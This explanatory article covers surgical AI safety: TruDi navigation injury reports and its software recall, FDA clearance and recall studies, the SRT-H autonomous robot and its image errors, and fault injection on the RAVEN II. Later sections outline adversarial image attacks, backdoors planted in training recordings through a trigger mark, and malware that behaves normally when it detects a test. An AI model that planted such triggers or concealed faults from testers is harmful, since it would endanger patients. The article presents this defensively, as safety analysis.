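The increase from 8 reports in about three years to at least 100 in about four looks dramatic. It amounts to roughly nine times as many reports a year. But nobody has published the number of operations in either period. If surgeons performed *N*₁ operations with TruDi before the change and *N*₂ after it, the number of reports per operation changed by a factor of

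(100 / *N*₂) / (8 / *N*₁) = 12.5 · *N*₁ / *N*₂

If use of the system grew threefold, reports per operation roughly quadrupled, but if it grew twelvefold, the risk per operation hardly changed. Some growth is very likely, because TruDi was new in the earlier period, which also included 2020, when hospitals postponed many operations because of the pandemic. Twelvefold growth would be large, but it cannot be ruled out for a product that started from nothing.

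New reporting habits or publicity may also have raised the count, as they may have for surgical robots in 2013. The law firm Morgan & Morgan now has a page for patients who suspect that TruDi contributed to their injuries, which will make any future increase even harder to interpret.

The larger problem for the lawsuits is that most injury reports concern the location of instruments, whereas the advertised AI labels anatomy and plans a path. A wrong location is more likely to come from errors in tracking or in registration, which aligns the scan with the patient. The AI could be responsible if the software also used its labels for registration, but nothing in Acclarent's public description suggests this. A surgeon might also describe a mislabelled artery as a location error, because in both cases the instrument ends up somewhere unexpected.

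A third possibility is that Acclarent's software changes introduced ordinary faults alongside the AI, and there is good evidence that at least one did. In September 2023 Acclarent began a recall because the system displayed the wrong position for the tip of the TruDi Curette. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and lists 141 affected units with software version 2.3.1. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with that system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

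The recall notice lists leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences, and both also appear in the injury reports. The notice doesn't mention AI or rule it out. It is weaker evidence about the strokes, because it covers the curette and both lawsuits concern balloon procedures. Still, it confirms that a software change can make TruDi display an instrument in the wrong place, the kind of error that most of the injury reports allege.

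Reports about other AI devices show how easily the cause of a problem can be mistaken. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, found only one missed event, and traced some of the others to problems with displaying data. The company has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain every incident fully. But a doctor who sees only the screen would have trouble telling a display fault from an algorithm fault.

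On the public evidence, a software fault in TruDi could plausibly have caused some of the reported errors, and the recall documents one such fault. It is possible but unproven that machine learning caused the strokes.

### What evidence would settle the question

An investigator would first need to know which software version ran during each operation and whether the surgeon had switched on the AI features. If the features were off, they could hardly have misled the surgeon, but a fault elsewhere in the same update still might have. The table lists other information that would help distinguish the possible causes.

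| Possible cause | Could the advertised AI be responsible? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor registration | Only if it also influenced the alignment | Saved registration points; landmark checks during surgery |
| Wrong instrument position | Only if the update also changed the tracking software | Bench tests of the same instrument with the old and new versions |
| Mislabelled anatomy | Yes | The software's labels compared with an expert's on the same scan |
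| Unsuitable path | Yes | The saved path compared with the patient's anatomy |
| Error by the surgeon or the monitoring staff | No, unless false information caused it | Camera video and monitoring records |

If the system saved its raw data, engineers could replay an operation with the AI on and then off. If the instrument's position was the same in both runs, the AI would be an unlikely cause of a location error in that operation. A difference would be much stronger evidence that the AI caused the patient's injury than the timing of the reports is, though it would not be proof.

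To judge whether TruDi became more dangerous overall, researchers would need the number of operations and injuries with each software version. They would also need figures for similar operations with other navigation systems, because sinus surgery occasionally damages an artery even when the navigation is accurate. Acclarent or Integra probably has the sales records and software histories needed for a rough estimate. Some material in both lawsuits is under court protection, so the public may not see the best evidence even if it exists.

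### Clearance by comparison

TruDi reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. FDA (2020) found TruDi substantially equivalent in January 2020, and FDA (2023) found the same for version 3 in July 2023, four weeks after receiving the application.

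Tests for this procedure often involve no patients. The evidence for version 2 of TruDi consisted of non-clinical tests, including one of location accuracy (Innolitics). A TruDi probe was also cleared without clinical data, after bench tests found a mean navigation error of 0.43 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.15 mm (Innolitics).

The curette that Acclarent later recalled had also passed its tests, which included simulated use on cadavers and a bench test that required a navigation error of no more than 2 mm RMS (Innolitics). RMS, or root mean square, is the square root of the average squared error, so a device can pass despite occasional larger errors. For example, nine measurements off by 1 mm and one off by 5 mm give an RMS of 1.84 mm.

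The curette's August 2020 clearance describes it as compatible with TruDi version 2.0 and later, but its bench test could not cover versions that did not yet exist. Version 2.3.1 introduced the discrepancy three years after the curette met its accuracy limit. Repeating the bench test on every instrument with each new software version might well have caught it.

A manufacturer must apply for a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change meets that standard. It is unclear whether TruSeg and TruPath had their own clearance. Walker records that when Ralph tried to obtain evidence, Acclarent's lawyer offered a sworn statement on whether the FDA had approved the addition of AI.

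Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. Makers can justify these devices by comparing them with older ones that had no AI. The comparison is reasonable when engineers understand how the new device differs from the old one. It is less convincing for a learned program, which may work well on most scans but fail on unusual anatomy that the older device never had to interpret. But requiring a clinical trial for every software update would delay corrections such as version 2.3.2. A better compromise would be to require trials for new functions that influence where a surgeon cuts, and bench tests for smaller changes.

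### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give some indication of how often problems emerge after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Each combination of a recall number and a device counted as one recall, so one device could have several. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

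Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which the study describes as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a share of recalls, not of devices, and the study estimates that 96.6% of AI devices had no recall in their first year. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared a year ago can only have had an early recall. Late recalls will lower the percentage as these devices age.

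Among recalled devices, those without reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, against 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. After adjusting for factors such as the device's specialty and year of clearance, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Validation may prevent faults, but careful companies may also be more likely both to validate their devices and to design them well.

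A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, and 43 of them were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated recall hazard 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower risk.

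Neither study's figures separate faults in the AI from other faults in the same device. A recall for a defective cable or, as with TruDi's curette, an unspecified software change is little evidence about machine learning. The FDA's incident reports have the same problem. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices, but only a small share of them, at least 115, mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

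### Who checks the software

The FDA had built up a group of specialists who could look for such faults before a device went on sale. They tested AI models in many clinical situations, trying to make them fail, and checked whether the models' performance declined over time. Current and former employees told Reuters that the main unit had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, when the Trump administration began cutting staff. About 15 were laid off or left. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled.

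A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and continues to recruit experts. The agency could keep those standards and still have less time to apply them to each device. The FDA has now authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022. The cuts cannot have contributed to the strokes in the two lawsuits, which happened earlier, in 2022 and 2023, but they could make future faults harder to catch.

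The EU's AI Act will add requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in medical devices that already need an independent assessment under EU device law. Until then, their manufacturers must comply with that law but not with the AI Act's additional requirements for high-risk systems.

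## When a robot acts on what it sees: autonomous surgery and image errors

Unlike TruDi, a robot that chooses its movements from camera images can act on a wrong picture without a surgeon. If it mistakes one tube for another, it will clip the wrong one unless a person or another safeguard stops it in time.

One such robot is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical. In *SRT-H*, published in Science Robotics in July 2025, Kim, Chen and colleagues report that the robot successfully completed one phase of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders in the study, without human intervention.

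In this phase, a surgeon clips shut and cuts the cystic duct, which carries bile from the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. SRT-H, which controls a da Vinci robot adapted for research, grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube, cuts it, and then does the same to the other. These steps and the return movements between them make up 17 tasks.

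### How images become movements

SRT-H learned by imitation. People steered the robot through each task many times while a computer recorded the images and movements, and two neural networks learned to reproduce what they had done. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers call a program that turns observations into actions a policy. SRT-H's high-level policy chooses what to do, and its low-level policy works out how to move. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, they work together as follows:

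1. A camera inside the body, the endoscope, films the scene, and two small cameras on the robot's wrists film it from close by.
2. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images. It produces an instruction for the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube", a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right".
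3. If the flag is "no", the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If it is "yes", it receives the correction instead.
4. The low-level policy combines this instruction with the current images from all the cameras and generates about two seconds of movement: where each tip should go, how it should turn and how far its jaws should open.
5. The robot carries out 20 to 30 time steps of this movement, and the low-level policy then calculates the next movement from new images.

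The robot's controller turns the positions into motor commands, much as it does with a surgeon's input. A limit on motor current offers little protection against an image error, because a smooth movement to the wrong place draws no unusual current. The instructions passed between the two policies are in ordinary English, so a person can follow the robot's choices and, as The Robot Report describes, correct them by voice.

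*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training recordings, which include 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries on 34 pig tissues. In a recovery, the operator deliberately started with an instrument in a bad position and showed how to complete the task from there. A policy trained only on flawless operations would have no example of what to do after a mistake.

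### Eight successes in eight trials

Videos on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot making mistakes: it aimed the clip applier at both tubes at once, overshot a target with the clip applier, and missed the gallbladder with the gripper. Each time, the high-level policy issued a correction and the robot recovered.

DeepLearning.AI's summary says that this policy chose the right task 97% of the time, judged correctly in 95% of cases whether a correction was necessary, and picked the right one of 18 kinds of correction 70% of the time. Suppose that each of the 17 tasks depended on a single choice with a 97% chance of being right, and that the robot could never recover from a wrong one. It would complete an operation with a probability of

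0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60

and eight operations in a row with a probability of less than 2%. The real policy makes many choices during each task, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the ability to recover contributed a great deal to the result.

Eight trials are too few to establish how reliable SRT-H is. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. SRT-H was also nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, although it moved more smoothly. For that comparison, the team modified the instruments so that they made the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either.

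This test was far from surgery on a living patient. The gallbladders came from dead animals, so there was no breathing, heartbeat or active bleeding. People loaded the clips and changed the instruments. Hansen and colleagues explain that, before the training recordings, staff dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible, which is itself a difficult part of the operation. A third robot arm held the tissue still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. Zhang and colleagues write that SRT-H operated on "a lifelike patient", which makes the test sound closer to surgery than it was. *SutureBot* (2025) says that clipping and cutting require less dexterity than suturing.

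### Operations on live animals

In 2025, Long and colleagues used learned policies on a live animal, but only for assistive tasks such as holding tissue aside and placing clips. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, went further by training one to remove a rabbit's appendix. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. They then tested the policy on four others, using two robot arms. It completed the operation in three of them, including the final cut with an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts tissue with an electric current. In the fourth, a safeguard on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

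In the three completed operations, the policy controlled the arms for only 15 to 34 seconds each. The surgeon placed the instruments and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the program meant to identify the phase from camera images had proved unreliable.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a system with a less dangerous task, controlling the camera view throughout complete soft-tissue operations on live subjects. A bad decision by such a system spoils the surgeon's view but does not cut anything. At a conference in 2026, Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). By contrast, the humanoid robots that removed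 gallbladders from live pigs in San Diego were under a surgeon's remote control, as the title of the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) indicates.

### How one pixel becomes two millimetres

Many robots judge distance with two cameras side by side, much as people do with two eyes. A point on the tissue appears at slightly different places in the two images. The software finds the matching points and measures this shift, called the disparity. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *d* the disparity, the depth is

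*Z* = *f* · *B* / *d*

Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 5 mm apart and tissue 100 mm away. The disparity is then 1,000 · 5 / 100 = 50 pixels. If the software matches a point wrongly by one pixel and measures 49, it calculates a depth of 102.0 mm. If it measures 51, it calculates 98.0 mm. For small errors in general,

depth error ≈ *Z*² / (*f* · *B*) · disparity error

Because depth enters as a square, moving the camera closer helps a great deal:

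| Distance to tissue | Disparity | Depth error from one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 100 pixels | 0.5 mm |
| 100 mm | 50 pixels | 2.0 mm |
| 150 mm | 33 pixels | 4.5 mm |

Zhang and colleagues use 1 mm as the largest clinically acceptable deviation of an instrument's tip. At a depth of 100 mm, a one-pixel error changes the calculated depth by 2 mm, twice that limit. The same error moves a point sideways by only 0.1 mm, so an image can look aligned on a screen while the depth is wrong by 2 mm. If the software places the tissue 2 mm too far away, a robot that moves its tip to the calculated surface pushes 2 mm into the tissue, and if it places the tissue 2 mm too close, the jaws may close without gripping anything.

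Averaging over many points reduces random matching errors, but it doesn't help when something, such as a bright reflection, shifts a whole patch of the image in the same direction. Reducing the resolution to save computing time also makes each pixel of error more significant. At half the width and height, the focal length in this example falls to 500 pixels, and a one-pixel error in the smaller image corresponds to 4 mm.

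SRT-H uses wrist cameras to help it judge depth, but it learns its movements directly from the images, so an engineer cannot simply read off an estimated distance and compare it with the true distance.

Yee and colleagues found that errors of a few millimetres can also matter to a learned policy. Their depth readings came from a distance sensor on the instrument and arrived about a third of a second later than the readings of its angle. Correcting the delays reduced the depth error during movement from 2.69 to 1.36 mm. In 16 simulator runs each, a policy trained on corrected recordings successfully lifted the appendix 81% of the time, compared with 19% for a policy trained on uncorrected ones.

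### A precise movement to the wrong tube

An error in recognition can be much larger than an error in depth. Suppose a robot has to clip the artery, but its software has labelled the duct, 8 mm away, as the artery. The distance between the tip and its proper target has two parts:

tip − artery = (tip − chosen tube) + (chosen tube − artery)

The robot's movement error is perhaps 0.3 mm, while the wrong label adds an error of 8 mm. A better motor or a more accurate encoder reduces only the movement error. The robot still places its clip in the middle of the wrong tube, the sensors confirm that it reached the position the software set, and the tip never breaks the rule against jumping more than 1 mm.

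In SRT-H's task, confusing these two tubes would probably do limited harm, because each gets three clips and a cut. It is more dangerous to mistake the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, for the cystic duct, because cutting it causes a serious injury. Surgeons therefore expose the area until they can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, which they call the critical view of safety.

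SRT-H was trained on the assumption that somebody had already done this. Its labels refer to the "left tube", which Hansen and colleagues describe as typically the cystic duct, and the "right tube", typically the artery. The labels identify the tubes only by position, so they depend on there being two separate tubes in the usual arrangement.

Yee and colleagues' robot switched on the cutting current only if the policy requested it twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock permitted it. In all 108 recorded samples of cutting under the policy's control, the jaws were closed. These conditions are a sensible protection against burning tissue with an open instrument, but among them only the operator could check which tissue was between the jaws.

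Researchers have begun to test recognition separately from movement. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of eight tasks for robots that follow written instructions, begins with a single object and no distractions. Its second level adds similar-looking objects, and in one task the robot must clip a designated segment of a vessel that has several possible sites. A robot that passes the first level and fails the second can move well enough but chooses the wrong target.

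### Smoke, blood and glare

Surgery itself degrades the camera images. Electrosurgery produces smoke, which reduces contrast and hides fine edges. Blood can cover the boundary between two structures and give them the same colour. Wet tissue reflects the endoscope's light, and the bright spot appears at a different place in each camera's image. Software that matches the two spots calculates the depth of the reflection instead of the depth of the tissue.

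These problems are at least visible, so a person watching the screen has a chance to stop the robot. Training can also help. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that policies trained on deliberately varied scenes remained robust when blood was present.

The SRT-H team tested its robot on tissue stained with red dye to imitate blood. The robot performed well even though it had not seen tissue like this in training. The result is encouraging evidence that the robot can handle changes in colour, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a bleeding artery, where blood can completely cover the tubes within seconds and keep changing the scene while the robot works.

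### Scenes unlike the training data

A network can also make mistakes on a clear image if the image differs from its training data. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of their pig tissues because the artery crossed the duct or branched abnormally. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but patients with unusual anatomy also need surgery, and a policy trained on these recordings has no example of how to operate on them.

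Yee and colleagues' phase program had to recognise four phases: approaching with the gripper, lifting, approaching with the cutter and cutting. On the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of the control steps, about as often as random guessing would. The researchers blame the change of endoscope between the recordings and the operations, although a person would have had no difficulty with the new images.

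The fault had already appeared in bench tests, when the robot operated on a rabbit cadaver. The program typically reached the final phase within 10.6 seconds and stayed there. Its designers had allowed it to move only forward through the phases, because a real operation proceeds that way. This rule prevents the robot from jumping back and forth between phases, but it also prevents it from going back after advancing too early.

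In the simulator, the team measured how a wrong phase affects the policy. With the correct phase, the policy lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed the instrument's jaws on tissue in 81% of 16 runs. When a program trained on the demonstration videos supplied the phase, the same policy did so in 25%. The share of runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point in the abdominal wall rose from 19% to 50%.

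A network can also learn a rule that works on its training recordings but fails in use. Yee and colleagues withheld the current position of the jaws from their policy because, when given it, the policy learned to keep closing the jaws just because they were already closing. They noticed this shortcut, but others may stay hidden until the robot meets a situation where the rule fails, so some designers add a monitor that detects unfamiliar images during the operation.

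### Images altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a learned model misreads it. Let *x* be an image, written as a list of brightness values, and *f*(*x*) the network's answer. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

The second condition means that no single value may change by more than *ε*. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an *ε* of 4 allows a change of less than 2%, which a person would hardly notice. If the network controls movement, the attacker may instead look for a permitted change that shifts the robot's target as far as possible.

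It seems odd that such small changes could matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network calculated a weighted sum of all the brightness values, with weights *w*ᵢ. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights by *ε* and lowers those with negative weights by *ε*, the sum rises by

*ε* · Σ|*w*ᵢ|

A colour image of 960 by 540 pixels has about 1.56 million values, so an attacker can make over a million tiny changes that all push the result the same way. Random camera noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. In a weighted sum with weights of similar size, the deliberate change has about 1,250 times the typical effect of the noise, the square root of the number of values. Real networks are more complicated, but often behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are small. A robot can therefore pass every test with a noisy camera and still be vulnerable to this attack.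 A mathematical proof that no change within *ε* alters the answer would rule out the attack, but only for the images and the size of change that it covers.

The attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the policy. Malware on the control PC, like that in the RAVEN II experiment of 2016, might do this. The attacker would probably also need to know the network or have a similar one to practise on. SRT-H's high-level policy uses five images at a time and decides again three seconds later. Because the scene also changes constantly, one altered image might have little lasting effect. But the attacker would not need to control the movement directly. The wrong phases in Yee and colleagues' simulator arose by accident, and an altered video that produced the same phases would have misled the policy just as badly.

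### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a program or learned model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. For a surgical policy, the trigger could be a small coloured mark on an instrument. The attacker adds training recordings in which this mark appears together with a wrong movement. The network learns to make that movement when the mark is present, but otherwise operates as well as one trained only on normal recordings.

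This is the learned equivalent of dormant malware, and ordinary tests miss it for the same reason. It is harder to find by inspection because a backdoor consists of slightly different values among a network's millions of numbers, while malware adds instructions that an expert can read. The image-reading part of Yee and colleagues' policy alone has 85.7 million of these numbers. Comparing the installed network with the manufacturer's copy would reveal a later change, but not a backdoor that was already there when training ended.

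Developers of surgical policies often start from networks that others have trained, and they increasingly share data. Hansen and colleagues' recordings are public, as are Yee and colleagues'. Sharing lets other researchers check the work, and neither team reports any tampering. But developers who use shared data should record where each demonstration came from and verify that nobody has changed it since. Hansen and colleagues reviewed every recording to make sure it showed a complete and correct task. Such a review would probably catch an obviously wrong movement but could miss a small error that an attacker had designed to look like normal variation.

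### How much worse than a surgeon?

Repeated imaging reduces some of these dangers. A robot that takes a new image every few moments can notice that it has missed and try again, as SRT-H did. If each look has a 5% chance of missing a mistake, and the looks are independent, the chance of missing it twice in a row is 0.25%. This reasoning works well for a gripper that has slipped but badly for unusual anatomy, because the second image shows the same anatomy and will probably lead to the same error. Trying again also cannot undo a cut, though a robot can reposition a clip applier before it closes. The SRT-H paper itself describes recovering from "small, non-critical mistakes".

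A deliberate attack also requires access to the camera feed, the installed network or the training data. Anyone with such access may have simpler ways to cause harm, such as shutting the robot down. Accidental errors are the more pressing concern for now because they can happen without it. Yee and colleagues encountered one as soon as they used a different endoscope. Attacks could matter more if hospitals let robots operate without close supervision. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous robot has no surgeon watching in real time to notice a problem.

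The most persuasive objection is that human surgeons misidentify anatomy too. They also work through smoke and blood, and sometimes cut the common bile duct, mistaking it for the cystic duct. It would be unreasonable to demand that a robot never make this mistake, but it should make it no more often than surgeons do. Showing this takes far more than eight trials. If surgeons injured the duct in one operation in 300, researchers would need about 900 consecutive injury-free operations to conclude with 95% confidence that a robot did better.

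Even if robots made errors at the same average rate as surgeons, the pattern would be different. Surgeons differ from one another, while every robot with the same software would tend to make the same mistake with the same anatomy. A hospital could see no problem for years and then encounter the one kind of patient whose images its robots misread. But once the manufacturer understood the error, it could fix it in every robot.

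### Testing in simulated operating rooms

Nobody can run 900 trials on patients to find out whether a robot is ready for patients, so developers increasingly turn to simulation. Yee and colleagues built a virtual copy of their bench, with six soft organs reconstructed from depth images, and compared 31 versions of their policy in it. The usual way to compare learned policies is cheaper. It measures how closely each one's predicted movements match those of the surgeon in recordings that it did not train on. The simulator contradicted this measure. The table shows what happened as the team allowed training to adjust more layers, or blocks, of the image-reading network:

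| Blocks adjusted | Prediction error on recordings | Runs with an instrument straying from its entry point | Runs with a successful approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

A developer who looked only at the prediction error would have chosen the last version, which was the most dangerous. A recording shows what the surgeon did next, whatever the policy predicts, whereas in the simulator each mistake changes the next image the policy has to act on. With 16 runs per version, the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain, but the difference between the first and last is clear.

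The simulator's estimates of absolute risk were less accurate. Instruments strayed in 19% of the chosen version's simulated runs but did not stray during about 18 minutes of bench operation on a cadaver. The team had not matched the virtual tissue's stiffness to the real specimen, and used the simulator to compare designs, not to predict their safety.

Soft tissue is difficult to simulate because it stretches, tears and bleeds in ways that equations capture poorly. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) tried to learn this behaviour from video instead. Their model takes an image and the robot's next 12 movements and generates the 12 images that should follow. The robot's control policy responds to the last image, and the cycle repeats. A second program, trained on 2,310 video clips, classifies each attempt as a success or failure. The team compared these results with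 trials on a real robot. Policies that did well in the generated video also tended to do well in reality at needle handling and knot tying on a practice pad. The results for pig gallbladders were promising but preliminary.

Simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be wrong. If a simulator overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be perfect. The gallbladder recordings also contain successes and recoveries but no outright failures. A model trained without videos of torn ducts may generate an intact duct even when the robot pulls too hard. Zbinden and colleagues still regard trials on real hardware as an essential final step.

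Unberath's group at Johns Hopkins also simulates the room around the robot. In the example he presented, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects after an operation. Health Data Management reports that the researchers first tried variations of the task in a digital replica of an operating room, then ran a selected version of the software on a physical robot in a mock one. The method suits surgical robots as well. Testers can concentrate on accuracy when a robot follows a fixed plan, but when it chooses its own next move, they must also vary the anatomy, the lighting and the camera position.

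Ten kinds of lighting, ten camera positions, ten levels of smoke and twenty anatomies give 20,000 scenes. At one minute each, a single real robot would need 333 hours, not counting the time to prepare fresh tissue. In simulation, many computers can share the runs. The simulated test could reveal that a policy confuses two tubes only when smoke coincides with a low camera angle, a combination that a few bench trials would probably never include. It would not reveal a backdoor unless one of the scenes contained the trigger.

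## Checking a controller before use: hazard analysis, fault injection and proof

A simulated operating room tests only the conditions that someone thought to include, so engineers have to work out how the robot could hurt a patient before they decide what to test or prove.

### Listing the dangerous commands

AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 asked which parts could break, but at Tyler none had. Leveson later developed a method that also covers accidents without a broken part, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst proceeds as follows:

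1. Define the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: which component or person commands which, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe. It may be missing when the machine needs it, come in the wrong state or at the wrong time, last too long or too briefly, or go out correctly without the machine obeying it.
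4. Trace how each unsafe command could arise, for example from a wrong input, a faulty calculation, a lost message or an outdated record of the machine's state.

Alemzadeh and colleagues applied the method to the RAVEN II after reviewing almost 1,500 accident reports on surgical robots. One danger they identified is that the robot's two computers may record different pedal positions. If the control PC records the pedal as up while the safety processor records it as down, the brakes are off and the arms may move unintentionally. In the opposite case, the surgeon presses the pedal and nothing happens. A single corrupted message between the computers can cause either mismatch, even when both are working correctly.

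The method cannot prove that the list is complete. It requires the analyst to ask the same questions about every command, but the analyst can still overlook a command or a cause.

### Corrupting the robot on purpose

The team then used fault injection to find out what the robot would do in 45 of these scenarios. While the robot replayed a recorded surgical movement, the fault-injection software corrupted a chosen value at one of 25 places in the control program. A microcontroller controlled the start button so that the experiments could run unattended.

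At first, the injection tool briefly paused the program to change a value. The control loop had a one-millisecond deadline, so the pause itself made the instruments vibrate and move. The team had to build the faults for this loop into the program beforehand.

| Corrupted value | Runs | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal signal, flipping on and off | 20 | Stopped, or made small jumps |
| Measured motor position | 10 | The command limit responded and the robot stopped |
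| Estimated motor speed, now and then set to zero | 5 | An instrument overshot during start-up and hit the floor of the surgical field |
| Calculated motor command, fixed at one value | 1 | Both arms jumped abruptly and cables broke on each |
| Motor command on its way to the interface boards | 5 | The arms jumped and cables broke, then the software stopped the robot |
| Safety processor's state as the PC reads it, now and then wrong | 10 | Repeated its start-up endlessly, or applied and released the brakes over and over |

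Each broken cable put the robot out of action for almost an hour, so the team repeated the most violent fault injections only a few times. Of 23 scenarios with corrupted console inputs or calculations, six led to unintended movement, a collision or cable damage. The command limit caught nine, three had no effect, and four left the robot hanging harmlessly. These counts add up to 22, not 23.

Faults in communication with the interface boards or the safety processor were more numerous but had less dramatic effects, leaving the robot unable to start, stuck or unresponsive in 17 scenarios. The robot had no way to monitor this communication or the start-up movement in which the instrument hit the floor. Finding these gaps is useful because engineers can add the missing monitoring before anyone is hurt.

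Alemzadeh and colleagues ran 2,146 injections, but the testing was less thorough than that total suggests. Most of the faults had no visible effect, often because the false value was within the normal range, and in other cases the robot crashed before recording what happened. The team based its detailed findings on 368 injections that it observed and wrote down by hand.

### How many tests are enough?

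The formula for missing a dormant trigger, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the probability that a robot that fails in a fraction *p* of procedures gets through *n* of them without a failure. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need this probability to be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

To support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 procedures without a failure. If each procedure took two hours, one robot would have to operate day and night for nearly seven years. If one procedure goes wrong, the number required rises to about 47,000. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero, because the new version may contain a new fault, as TruDi's version 2.3.1 did.

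If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a hidden failure, 500 tests will still miss it about 61% of the time. No amount of testing will expose malware that detects a test and behaves normally during it.

Fault injection needs far fewer runs because it doesn't wait for the fault to occur. The rate of harm is roughly

rate of harm = rate of faults × share of faults that the safeguards miss

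If a fault occurs in 1 procedure in 10,000 and the safeguards miss at most a tenth of such faults, the fault causes harm in at most 1 procedure in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need 300,000 procedures without harm to show this with 95% confidence. If testers inject the fault instead, the safeguards need to stop the robot only 29 times in a row to show, with the same confidence, that they miss fewer than a tenth of such faults. Testers must still estimate the fault rate separately, and the injected faults must resemble real ones. The second requirement is the main weakness of the method, because testers cannot inject kinds of fault they have not thought of.

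### A robot that shares the scalpel with the surgeon

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. An instructive example concerns an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where the eye sockets, ear canals, major arteries and nerves lie close together (*Finding and Fixing Software Bugs in Surgical Robots*, Medical Design Briefs). The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. A sensor measures how hard the surgeon pushes, and the robot moves the tool in response.

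Before the operation, the surgeon marks off the safe region with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. The tool moves freely until it comes within a distance *D* of a boundary. It then meets growing resistance as it gets closer, and it should stop at the boundary.

An early version of the controller achieved this by slowing the tool as a whole. In experiments it kept the tool inside the boundaries, but it also slowed the tool when the surgeon was pulling away from one. The engineers therefore wrote a new rule that reduced only the part of the movement directed at the boundary. If *v* is the tool's velocity, *d* its distance from the boundary and *n* an arrow of length 1 pointing from the boundary into the safe region, then

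new velocity = *v* − (1 − *d*/*D*) · (*v* · *n*) · *n*

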